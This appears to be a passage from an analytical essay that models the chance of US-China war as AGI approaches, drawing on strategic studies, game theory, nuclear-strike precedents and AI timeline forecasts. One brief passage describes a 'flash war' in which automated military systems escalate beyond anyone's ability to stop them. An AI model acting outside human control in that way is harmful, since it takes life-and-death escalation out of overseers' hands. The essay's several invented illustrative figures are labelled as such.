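The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries about the opposite problem, that slow progress leaves rivals uncertain about each other for too long. In her chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is the "pre-AGI zone", when states don't know their rivals' capabilities or how those rivals intend to use them.

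Kreps builds on the security dilemma, an idea the political scientist Robert Jervis developed in the 1970s. A state that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is for attack or defence tends to assume the worst and build up its own forces, which alarms the rival. AI makes the problem harder because the important progress is in data, code and private computing clusters, which can't be counted the way missiles can. Much of it also belongs to companies whose plans may differ from their governments'. Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so on her view this uncertainty could last a long time.

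She also thinks AGI could make the world safer once it arrives. Governments might use it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and to notice when their own plans could escalate a crisis. Rivals could use separate systems as long as they shared some methods for testing their simulations. In the model, these uses would lower the aftermath rate, which is a separate reason to want AGI sooner.

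Suppose the uncertainty raises the hazard rate from 0.8% to 1.5% a year. This adds 0.105 to the sum of the yearly rates over 15 years, but only 0.035 over five. The difference of 0.07 is about half of what the three-year window contributes. On these numbers, moving faster would be worthwhile unless it added at least 0.07 to the window's contribution.

Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress. She assumes they could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, even if the models stayed secret. She admits that a state which reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. If progress were both fast and secret, what a government learned about its rival would also go out of date sooner.

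Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous in itself. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, little remains of the long approach to AGI that Kreps describes, so faster progress could not shorten it by much.

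Brundage describes two ways this pace could lead to war between major powers. In a "flash war", automated military systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it, much as trading programs drove the stock market's flash crash in 2010. A state might also attack because it thinks its rival will soon have AI that could disable its nuclear forces or give the rival an unstoppable cyberweapon. Brundage calls this preemptive war, although the usual term would be preventive war, since the rival isn't about to attack. He points out that Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, while the situation with AI could change within weeks or months.

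The risk of preventive war supports a high value of a, but the risk of flash war supports it much less. Flash war depends on how fast weapons react and how much control militaries give them, and both could be dangerous during a slow takeoff. A longer period of risk might even give such accidents more chances to happen.

Brundage also has evidence that competition makes developers less careful. Companies building the most advanced models sometimes used to hold them back for months, but by 2025 they typically reported days or weeks of outside testing. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let them relax safeguards if competitors did. This shows that companies respond to pressure, but it is weaker evidence about how a president or general secretary would decide whether to start a war.

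The two arguments are partly about different periods. Kreps wants to shorten the wait for AGI, while takeoff speed concerns what happens after AI reaches roughly human level. Both arguments could be right if the safest path were a quick approach followed by a slow takeoff, though it is hard to see how anyone would arrange that, because the same competition drives both the approach and the takeoff.

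Kreps and Brundage disagree more sharply about how much rivals can see. Kreps expects that tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use would let rivals verify development and signal restraint. Brundage agrees that large computing clusters are traceable, but doubts that outside signs alone could reveal whether a cluster is doing civilian or military work. He thinks special hardware and software could make better checks possible, but past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. If AGI arrives before those checks are ready, its approach will be fast but not transparent, so Kreps's argument for speed will not apply.

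### Takeoffs that leave no time to react

A very fast takeoff might be fairly safe because a rival could not respond before it was over. According to IAPS, such a takeoff could catch China unawares, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage, so China would have less to fear. A takeoff that lasts months to years would probably give China both a reason to attack and the time to do it.

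The risk of war would then be highest at medium takeoff speeds. The table uses invented inputs to show how this could happen, assuming that 40% of attacks lead to a great-power war.

| Length of takeoff | Rival would want to attack | Rival could act in time | Chance of an attack | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60% | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |
| One year | 50% | 70% | 35% | 14% |
| Ten years | 5% | 100% | 5% | 2% |

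No single value of *a* fits this pattern. The figures imply an *a* of about 1.9 between ten years and one year, so a faster takeoff is much more dangerous in that range, but they imply only about 0.3 between one year and one month, which makes it safer.

The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on a personal blog, also argues that a fast takeoff would make war less likely. If the stronger state gets AGI first, the weaker one can do little about it. If the weaker state is closer to AGI, the stronger one still has to fear nuclear retaliation if it attacks. In a slow takeoff, the essay adds, a slim and possibly temporary lead is a poor reason to start a war. But it warns that a fast takeoff could worsen the problem of private information and lead to miscalculation.

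A rival may need more time to react than the length of takeoff suggests. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. If these problems reduced the chance of acting in time during a one-year takeoff from 70% to 20%, the chance of war would fall from 14% to 4%.

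IAPS is less sceptical. Its analysis gives the three claims behind mutual assured AI malfunction odds of about 70%, 60% and 60%, and counts the second as true only if China's actions delay the American project by at least six months. The chance that China acts and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 17%. If such a confrontation has even odds of becoming a great-power war, the risk of war is about 8%. These estimates apply to superintelligence and do not vary with takeoff speed, so they can help to estimate the level of risk but not a.

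The safety of a very fast takeoff also depends on surprise. A government that expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in a month would know that any attack would have to come before takeoff began, on much poorer evidence. The danger would then come earlier instead of disappearing. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Those doubts make a surprise more likely, at least while they last.

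### Whether nuclear deterrence limits the shift

All of this assumes that AGI could greatly change the balance of power. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney puts the chance that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. With that advantage, the country could break earlier agreements and the rest of the world could not stop it. (Delaney also wrote the IAPS analysis, so the two are not independent.) A reader who had spent time on the same question replied that the chance was under 10%, mainly because eliminating a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would be so hard.

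Fearon agrees with the sceptics, even though his work on commitment problems underlies much of the case for worrying. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, he argues that AGI would have to provide either a first strike that disarmed a nuclear rival or a nearly perfect defence against that rival's weapons, and he thinks both are very unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test in advance. The defender could add decoys, keep its control systems off outside networks and secretly choose its movements at random. However intelligent an AGI was, it could not predict those movements because it would lack the information.

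Missile defence has a similar problem. Even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city or released from an underwater drone near a port. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances on its own.

Fearon uses North Korea to show what this means for the balance of power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. A state that grew very rich through AGI would still have to fear a rival's nuclear weapons. The outcome of an intense crisis would depend largely on which side was willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war, and wealth does less to increase that willingness.

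In the numerical case for preventive war, if a war would always destroy at least half of what the states are fighting over, no change in their odds of winning could make it worthwhile for the declining state to fight. Suppose instead that AGI would let the rising state win a later war with almost no losses and take everything. The declining state could then count only on this year's benefits, worth 1, and would do better by fighting now even if the war destroyed 79% of the total. The argument therefore depends on whether AGI would let a state escape retaliation, and Fearon argues that it almost certainly would not.

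Someone who accepts his view should mainly reduce the starting figure of 0.15, whatever value they choose for a. Halving that figure would lower the risk for a three-year window from 14% to 7%. If a is 2, the risk for a one-year window would fall from 36% to 20%, so takeoff speed would still matter a lot.

Fearon finds it plausible that AGI would be more destabilising if it arrived sooner, because panicked responses and harmful uses would be more likely. He also accepts that AGI might weaken nuclear forces as currently deployed. States could restore their deterrents, but a fast takeoff might give an attacker an advantage before they finished. The attacker would face delays too, since new weapons need factories and armed forces have to learn to use them.

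His argument works better against wars of conquest than against smaller wars. For example, Fearon says better targeting could help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an attack. A war over Taiwan could kill far more than 1,000 soldiers without threatening the survival of either nuclear power. Such a war would count as a great-power war under Clare's broader definition, though not necessarily as a general war.

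Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike could still attack.

### What the formal models assume about timing

Four recent works use game theory to study parts of this problem. None estimates the probability of great-power war, but they show how timing can change what states want to do.

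*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states that must decide when to deploy AGI. More time for safety research makes the AGI more likely to be safe. If it is safe, the first state to deploy takes nearly the whole prize. If it isn't, both states suffer the same catastrophe, no matter which caused it.

For example, suppose AGI has an even chance of being safe, the prize is worth 5, a catastrophe costs each state 10, and deployment costs 1. The state that goes first can expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 − 1, or −3.5. The state that goes second gets none of the prize and can expect −5. Each therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If a catastrophe cost 100 instead of 10, both payoffs would fall by 45 and each state would still prefer to go first.

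Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back can avoid the disaster, so a worse disaster gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In Tan's race, holding back offers no protection, which helps to explain why states might speed up a takeoff they all fear.

Tan also considers what would happen if states could verify each other's progress. While checks showed that a rival was still years from AGI, the leader could be careful. Once a rival was close, the same information could lead the state that was behind to rush out an unsafe system. Kreps's transparency might therefore make most of a long approach to AGI safer but its last stage more dangerous. In Tan's model, however, the losing state can only deploy or wait. It can't attack, which is the choice that matters most for war.

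The pressure to rush also depends on the winner taking almost everything. If both states were sure of an equal share of the prize, neither would gain by deploying first. Fearon's argument suggests that a nuclear power would keep at least some bargaining power after losing the race. That would reduce the pressure to rush but not remove it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes the speed of progress more directly. In its model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and each round has a fixed chance that one of them develops AGI, which ends the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is slow to arrive, provided that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime.

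Suppose a country that breaks an agreement to be careful gains 20 from its better chance of being first but loses 10 from the extra risk of disaster, for a net gain of 10. If careful development yields 2 more in every round without AGI, cooperation is better only if there are more than five such rounds on average. The chance of AGI must therefore be below one in six per round. With one-year rounds, a 10% yearly chance of AGI would allow cooperation, but a 30% chance would not.

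The assumption about pay is doubtful, because a country that moves faster might also earn more from its AI before AGI arrives. If it did, a longer wait for AGI would strengthen the case for racing. The model also covers only the time before AGI, so it doesn't include takeoff speed. Abraham and colleagues combine instability between great powers with misuse and loss of control in a single cost term, so one can't work out how likely war is from their model.

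Root reaches a bleaker result. In his simplest game between the United States and China, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. Abraham and colleagues, however, found that repeated rounds can help, because each side can punish the other for racing. The effect of a longer contest therefore depends on what the players can do to each other during it. Root's games allow sabotage and strikes, but how often these would lead to a great-power war is a separate question.

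Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, come closest to addressing the commitment problem. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that those rivals would have less reason to start a preventive war. They combine policy proposals with formal models of costly signals, actions that a state with aggressive plans would lose too much by faking.

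A rapid increase in power makes signals of restraint less convincing. A government could publicly promise restraint, knowing that breaking its word would damage its reputation, but that damage might seem trivial once AI had made the country dominant. A fine that seems enormous today could also be small compared with the wealth AI might create. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it supports a higher value of a.

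The other main difficulty with promises is that intentions can change. A new government might not honour its predecessor's promises, and the same leaders might become more aggressive once they had the power to dominate. Changes of government are more likely over ten years than over one, so promises are more reliable in this respect when the window is short. If rivals expect to catch up eventually, a promise only has to hold until they do.

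Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical when rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's government. If the rival gave each of these even odds, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see a one-in-eight chance of its government being destroyed. Reassurance would then only have to bring that chance below the level at which war seemed worth the risk. A fast takeoff could make this harder, because the United States might not have shown that it could be trusted with a decisive advantage by the time the rival stopped doubting that one was possible.

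## What past shifts in power show about the timing of attacks

Nobody can directly measure the exponent *a* or the shape of the transition window, because AGI has not yet shifted power between great powers. The nearest precedents are cases in which a state watched a rival approach nuclear weapons and had to decide whether to attack first. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy (1987) expected a state's motive for preventive war to depend on how fast it thinks it is declining, how far behind it will end up, and how likely it considers a later war. In the AGI case, the first corresponds to takeoff speed and the second to the size of the advantage AGI would bring.

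### Three statistical studies

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. None of the targets had nuclear weapons yet. Even a cabinet member arguing for a strike in private was enough to count as serious consideration. States were more likely to attack or plan an attack if the two sides had a history of violent conflict or diverging foreign policy interests, or if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

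For violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and Fox and colleagues got the same numbers when they reran the analysis in 2020. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past violence almost certainly goes with a higher risk of attack, but the strength of the link is very uncertain. Modellers also can't use the coefficient directly as a multiplier on a hazard rate.

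That study explains who attacks better than it explains when. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) examines timing, using data from 1945 to 2001. It compares how often states at different stages of a nuclear weapons programme were attacked, counting all militarised conflicts, including clashes much smaller than wars. The closer a state came to having nuclear weapons, the greater its risk of being attacked, especially over territory. Once it had them, the risk dropped sharply, though not below the risk for states that had never sought them.

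This is the best evidence that a coming shift in power creates a temporary period of danger. States may seek nuclear weapons because they already have dangerous enemies, who might have attacked even without the programme. That could explain some of the rise, but it doesn't easily explain the drop, since a state has much the same enemies after it gets the bomb. The more serious weakness is that only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so the estimates for the last stages depend on very few countries.

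In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) tested the theory without relying on nuclear programmes. Preventive war depends on what leaders expect, but most data on national power describe only what a state has now. Bell and Johnson therefore used a statistical model to forecast states' power, and from those forecasts estimated each state's future chance of winning a war against a particular rival. When that chance rose, the rival became more likely to start a war against it.

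So larger expected shifts in power seem to make war more likely, but it's harder to say whether faster ones do. Estimating *a* requires comparing the same gain in power spread over one year and over five, which a finding about the size of the gain doesn't provide.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

Israel started looking for ways to stop Iraq's nuclear programme well before Iraq could have built a bomb. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Israel approached Iran about joint strikes in 1977, but Iran was not interested. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Within days, Iranian jets returning from a bombing raid attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, but did little damage. Israel destroyed the reactor in June 1981.

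Iraq's reactor was not yet running when Israel bombed it. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and it was subject to international inspections. Iraq was not close to building a weapon, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs if Israel had waited. Israel's government also argued that bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The deadline for an attack was therefore the reactor's start-up, years before Iraq could have had a bomb ready.

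Because Israel struck that early, it needed to destroy only one site, Osirak, which was the centrepiece of the Iraqi programme. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and no war followed.

The raid did not end Iraq's interest in the bomb, though. According to a Harvard Belfer Center summary of research on the raid, it led Iraq to make a far more focused and determined effort, which had brought the country to the threshold of a nuclear weapon by the 1991 Gulf War. The summary also distinguishes an attack on a research reactor from an attack on a state that is mastering every step of making nuclear fuel. A state at that later stage has more knowledge that bombs can't destroy.

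### The American decision not to attack China

President Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear programme at a much later stage, in the early 1960s, when American officials feared that China would soon become the fifth nuclear power. *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) reports that Kennedy thought China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. The options included sending saboteurs from Taiwan and attacking the facilities with tactical nuclear weapons. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

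Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the expected military losses. The United States already had a large nuclear arsenal and China had none. That was about as favourable a balance as a great power could hope for when attacking another, but it still wasn't favourable enough for the United States to attack.

It would be neat if states attacked programmes early and gave up on attacking them late, but other cases make the pattern less clear.

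| Target | Stage of the programme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Reactor not yet running | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor not yet running | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | At least 11 years before its first test | India planned attacks but didn't carry them out |
| North Korea, 1994 | 12 years before its first test | The United States considered an attack, then made a deal |
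| South Africa, 1970s | Apparently preparing a test | The Soviet Union asked for American help with an attack and didn't get it |
| China, early 1960s | Last few years before its first test | The United States considered an attack and rejected it |
| China, 1969 | Five years after its first test | The Soviet Union considered an attack but didn't carry it out |

India held back from attacking Pakistan, and the United States from attacking North Korea, more than a decade before either target tested a nuclear weapon (though Pakistan could probably have built one some time before its test). Being at an early stage of a weapons program was therefore not enough to bring on an attack. Iraq and Syria, which Israel did attack, also each had a single crucial facility and were weaker than Israel.

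These cases can be reconciled with Sobek and colleagues' finding that danger grows as a programme advances. As a state gets closer to a bomb, its rivals have a stronger motive to attack, but a limited strike becomes less likely to work because there are more sites to destroy and more people who know how to rebuild them. A frightened rival is then left with larger and riskier forms of conflict. For AGI, this would mean that sabotage and small strikes are most tempting fairly early, while the danger of a large war peaks closer to AGI's arrival.

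### Attacks that were part of existing wars

Most of the attacks on nuclear facilities came during wars that had started for other reasons. In 1942, during the Second World War, British commandos first tried to destroy the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear programme with heavy water. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic targets. These attacks are not evidence that nuclear programmes cause wars, because the wars had already begun.

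Between 1977 and 1980, Iran changed its mind about attacking Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and Iraq's invasion influenced that decision more than its nuclear programme did. Once two countries are at war, an attack on a nuclear site no longer risks starting one. Similarly, a war over Taiwan could make attacks on AI data centres more likely, even if neither side would have started a war over AI.

As of 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli attacks on Iraq and Syria. The United States and Israel have since used force against Iran's nuclear programme too, as the online journal Global Security Review notes. This counts against Fuhrmann and Kreps's argument that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied. They reasoned that Iran had no history of open war with either country and had spread its programme over many sites, some of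 them possibly secret. They never ruled out an attack, and their point about past violence may still hold, because Israel and Iran had exchanged missile fire by 2024. But dispersal did not protect Iran from attack, so dispersing data centres may not protect an AI project either.

Neither of the earlier Israeli strikes led to a war, but two cases are very little evidence about the risk of escalation. If each strike had a 78% chance of starting a war, there would be a 5% chance that neither did. Fuhrmann thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had not called off the attack she had approved. Pakistan was much better able to hit back at India than Syria was at Israel, and in this respect a conflict between the United States and China would look more like the South Asian case.

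### How far the comparison holds for AGI

Unlike most of the states in these studies, the United States and China both already have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes, and that international condemnation didn't seem to either. This is weak evidence that deterrence would fail to protect an AGI project, because the targets they studied had no nuclear weapons and could retaliate far less severely than the United States or China could.

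The individual cases also show leaders weighing the consequences of attacking, as American leaders did with China and North Korea. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he thought the political damage would be too great, although he expected no military difficulty. One possible explanation is that the statistics count attacks and serious plans to attack as the same outcome. A leader may be frightened enough to order plans for a strike whatever the likely consequences, then reject the plans because of those consequences.

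States have sometimes considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival's nuclear programme, but no great power has carried out such an attack on another. Some influential Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's facilities during their 1969 border crisis. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona after the Osirak raid but could not find a partner. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, when it was already under attack, but missed.

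*Unfair Fights* (Schub 2017) argues that the larger the initial gap in power between two states, the smaller the shift needed to make a peaceful bargain impossible. One reason is that a war tends to destroy less when the two sides are unevenly matched. Powell's condition shows how this could work. In the earlier example, a war between evenly matched states would destroy 20% of what was at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning had to go from 50% to more than 83% within a year before war became worthwhile for its rival. If the rising state instead starts with a 10% chance and a war would destroy only 5%, a rise to 17% within a year is enough.

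Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria fit this pattern. The United States and China are much more evenly matched, and Schub concludes that a rising state's approach to parity is not especially dangerous, although scholars have long considered it prone to war. This is moderately good news, but it doesn't remove the danger, because an AGI that gave its owner a decisive advantage would change the odds of winning by far more than 33 percentage points.

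Attackers would also know less about a rival's AI project than about a nuclear programme. Nuclear reactors and enrichment plants are large and take years to build, yet the United States failed to find some of Iraq's facilities before the 1991 war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even direct tests of an AI's abilities are often wrong. It adds that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win. Mistakes about a rival's progress have led to war before, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop weapons programmes that did not exist.

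Finally, the nuclear cases cover only slow shifts. Sobek and colleagues attribute the danger before a state gets the bomb partly to the gradual development of its programme, which gives its rivals time to settle their grievances by force. India had time to consider an attack on Pakistan on three occasions over about five years, but a government might have time to do so only once in a six-month takeoff. There are few faster cases to study, at least in economics, where Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid shifts in power as exceedingly rare. The nuclear cases are therefore a reasonable guide to a transition lasting several years, but they don't show whether shortening it from three years to one would make war more or less likely.

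### What this means for the hazard rate

The most useful lesson for the model is that the hazard rate should probably rise before AGI arrives instead of jumping when it does. In the example with a three-year window, one could replace the constant 5% a year with 2%, 4% and 9% in successive years. The total risk would be about the same, but more than half of it would come in the last year.

It is less clear that the rate of attacks would fall after AGI arrived. Nuclear weapons let a state retaliate against an attacker in a way it couldn't before. AGI would not automatically do the same, and it would add less for the United States and China because both can already retaliate with nuclear weapons. The rate might stay high until the other side caught up.

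Israel carried out both of the peacetime strikes that Fuhrmann and Kreps counted, each against a state that might have been trying to get nuclear weapons. Israel was the only nuclear power in its region and wanted to remain so. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although Israel's nuclear monopoly was only regional and its targets were weak.

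Sobek and colleagues also found that states with nuclear weapons were about as likely to be attacked as states that had never sought them, or somewhat more likely. If AGI followed the same pattern, the aftermath rate would not fall below the background rate, and an early arrival would no longer lower the total risk.

None of this gives a yearly rate for a war between the United States and China. The closest precedents are the three cases in which people in one great power wanted to attack another's nuclear programme: the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the United States and China in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union and China in 1969. None led to a war between the two states. If each case counts as three years, the nine years without a war rule out only rates above about 33% a year at the 5% level.

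The same three cases barely help in choosing between the example's 5% a year and the lower figure of 1.5%. Three windows would all pass without a war 64% of the time at the higher rate and 87% of the time at the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a 58% chance of being right.

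## Averaging over uncertain arrival dates and speeds

Each calculation so far has assumed a date on which the transition window opens and a length of time for which it stays open. Nobody knows either. The solution is to work out the chance of war for every combination of date and takeoff speed, multiply each result by the probability of that combination, and add everything up. In symbols:

P(war by H) = ∫∫ P(war by H | t, s) × f(t, s) dt ds

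H is the end of the forecast, t is the date on which the window opens, and s is the takeoff speed. The first term after the integral signs is the chance of war given that date and speed. The second, f(t, s), is the probability density, which shows how much probability lies near that pair. The integrals sum over all dates and speeds. Some of the probability must go to windows that open after H or never, and in those cases only the background rate applies.

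A sum over a few dates roughly approximates the same average. The sum below uses the chances of war from the earlier example, with a three-year window throughout. Its weights, like those chances, are invented.

| Window opens | Weight | War by end of 2050 | Weight × chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 50% | 21.8% | 10.9% |
| In 10 years | 25% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| In 20 years | 10% | 26.9% | 2.7% |
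| Not by the end of 2050 | 15% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 22.2% |

If the forecast ends in 2030 instead, only the earliest date makes a difference. A window that opens in three years will have been open for one year by then, which gives a 7.1% chance of war. In all other cases, the background rate alone gives a 3.1% chance. The average is 5.1%.

The 2030 forecast is much more sensitive to beliefs about AI than the 2050 forecast. If the weight on the three-year case rises from 10% to 80% and the other weights stay in the same proportions to each other, the chance of war by the end of 2030 rises from 3.5% to 6.3%. The chance by the end of 2050 barely changes, from 22.5% to 22.0%. The 2030 forecast depends mainly on whether a window has opened by then, whereas most of the possible windows have opened and closed by 2050, so their timing hardly affects the later forecast.

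The 2050 figure is so stable partly because the example assumes that the risk of war in the aftermath is only 0.4% a year. If it is 1.5%, the same change in beliefs raises the chance of war by 2050 from 28% to 34%, which is still a much smaller proportional change than the one for 2030. News that AGI is closer than expected should therefore change a forecast of war in the next few years more than a forecast for the middle of the century.

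### When forecasters expect AGI

By November 2026 there was plenty of such news. In August the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reported that its expected dates were only slightly earlier than before. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

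Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

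Some of the new dates come from simple extrapolations, which range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group also took its full model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This second method needs some caution because even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4%. Either something improbable happened or the model is wrong, and if it is wrong, the simulations that matched may also be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

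Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. This is a lower milestone than matching the best human minds. He has long given at least even odds of AGI by 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

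The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027* but expected slower progress than most of its team, gives a much wider range in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, so his estimates may have changed when theirs did.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
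| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | At least even odds by 2028 |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

Legg's odds for minimal AGI are close to those that Lifland and colleagues give for a much more capable AI, but the two forecasts express different views. AI that beat top experts at nearly everything would easily count as minimal AGI, so anyone who gives such AI a 65% chance before 2028 must give minimal AGI at least that chance, and probably a much higher one.

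Several of these forecasts also leave out futures that a war model should include. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Alexander assumes no international pause and no nuclear war, yet he sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for humans to stop. If there were a 20% chance of a pause that kept the window closed until after 2050, the example's chance of war by 2030 would fall from 5.1% to 4.7%, and the chance by 2050 from 22.2% to 21.3%. Ruling out nuclear war is more of a problem, because the model is meant to estimate the chance of great-power war.

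The accuracy of past forecasts offers some help in choosing between these. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts also expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast were stretched in the same way, AGI would be two to nine years away, though a rule that worked for six-month predictions may not work for longer ones. Todd's results are a reason to take early dates seriously, but 18 months of faster-than-expected progress can't show how likely progress is to stall in the 2030s.

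### From a capability trend to a date

METR also measures models' time horizons, which a modeller can extrapolate directly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In METR's original measurements, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If, for illustration, the best public models now have a horizon of 25 hours, reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours would take 6.3 doublings. At four months each, that is 25 months, so models would reach it around the end of 2028.

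Errors in measuring today's horizon would not change that date much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less reliable, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that is about five months of progress.

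Deciding which horizon would amount to AGI is much harder. The AI Futures Project says it isn't clear what horizon would correspond even to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. If the right threshold were ten working years, that would delay the date by only another 13 months. But a long horizon on software tasks might never be enough, because a computer can check the answers to most of those tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

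The trend therefore supports putting substantial weight on the next few years. It gives little guidance on how to spread the remaining weight over later dates, which depends on abilities the trend doesn't measure.

### How long takeoff might last

Fewer people publish probabilities for takeoff speed. Alexander does, measuring it as the gap between AGI, in his sense of the term, and AI that clearly outclasses the best human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under a year, 50% that it is under four years and 75% that it is under ten. For a more extreme kind of superintelligence, which could produce a century's worth of new technology in one year, he gives the same probabilities for gaps of under two, ten and 50 years.

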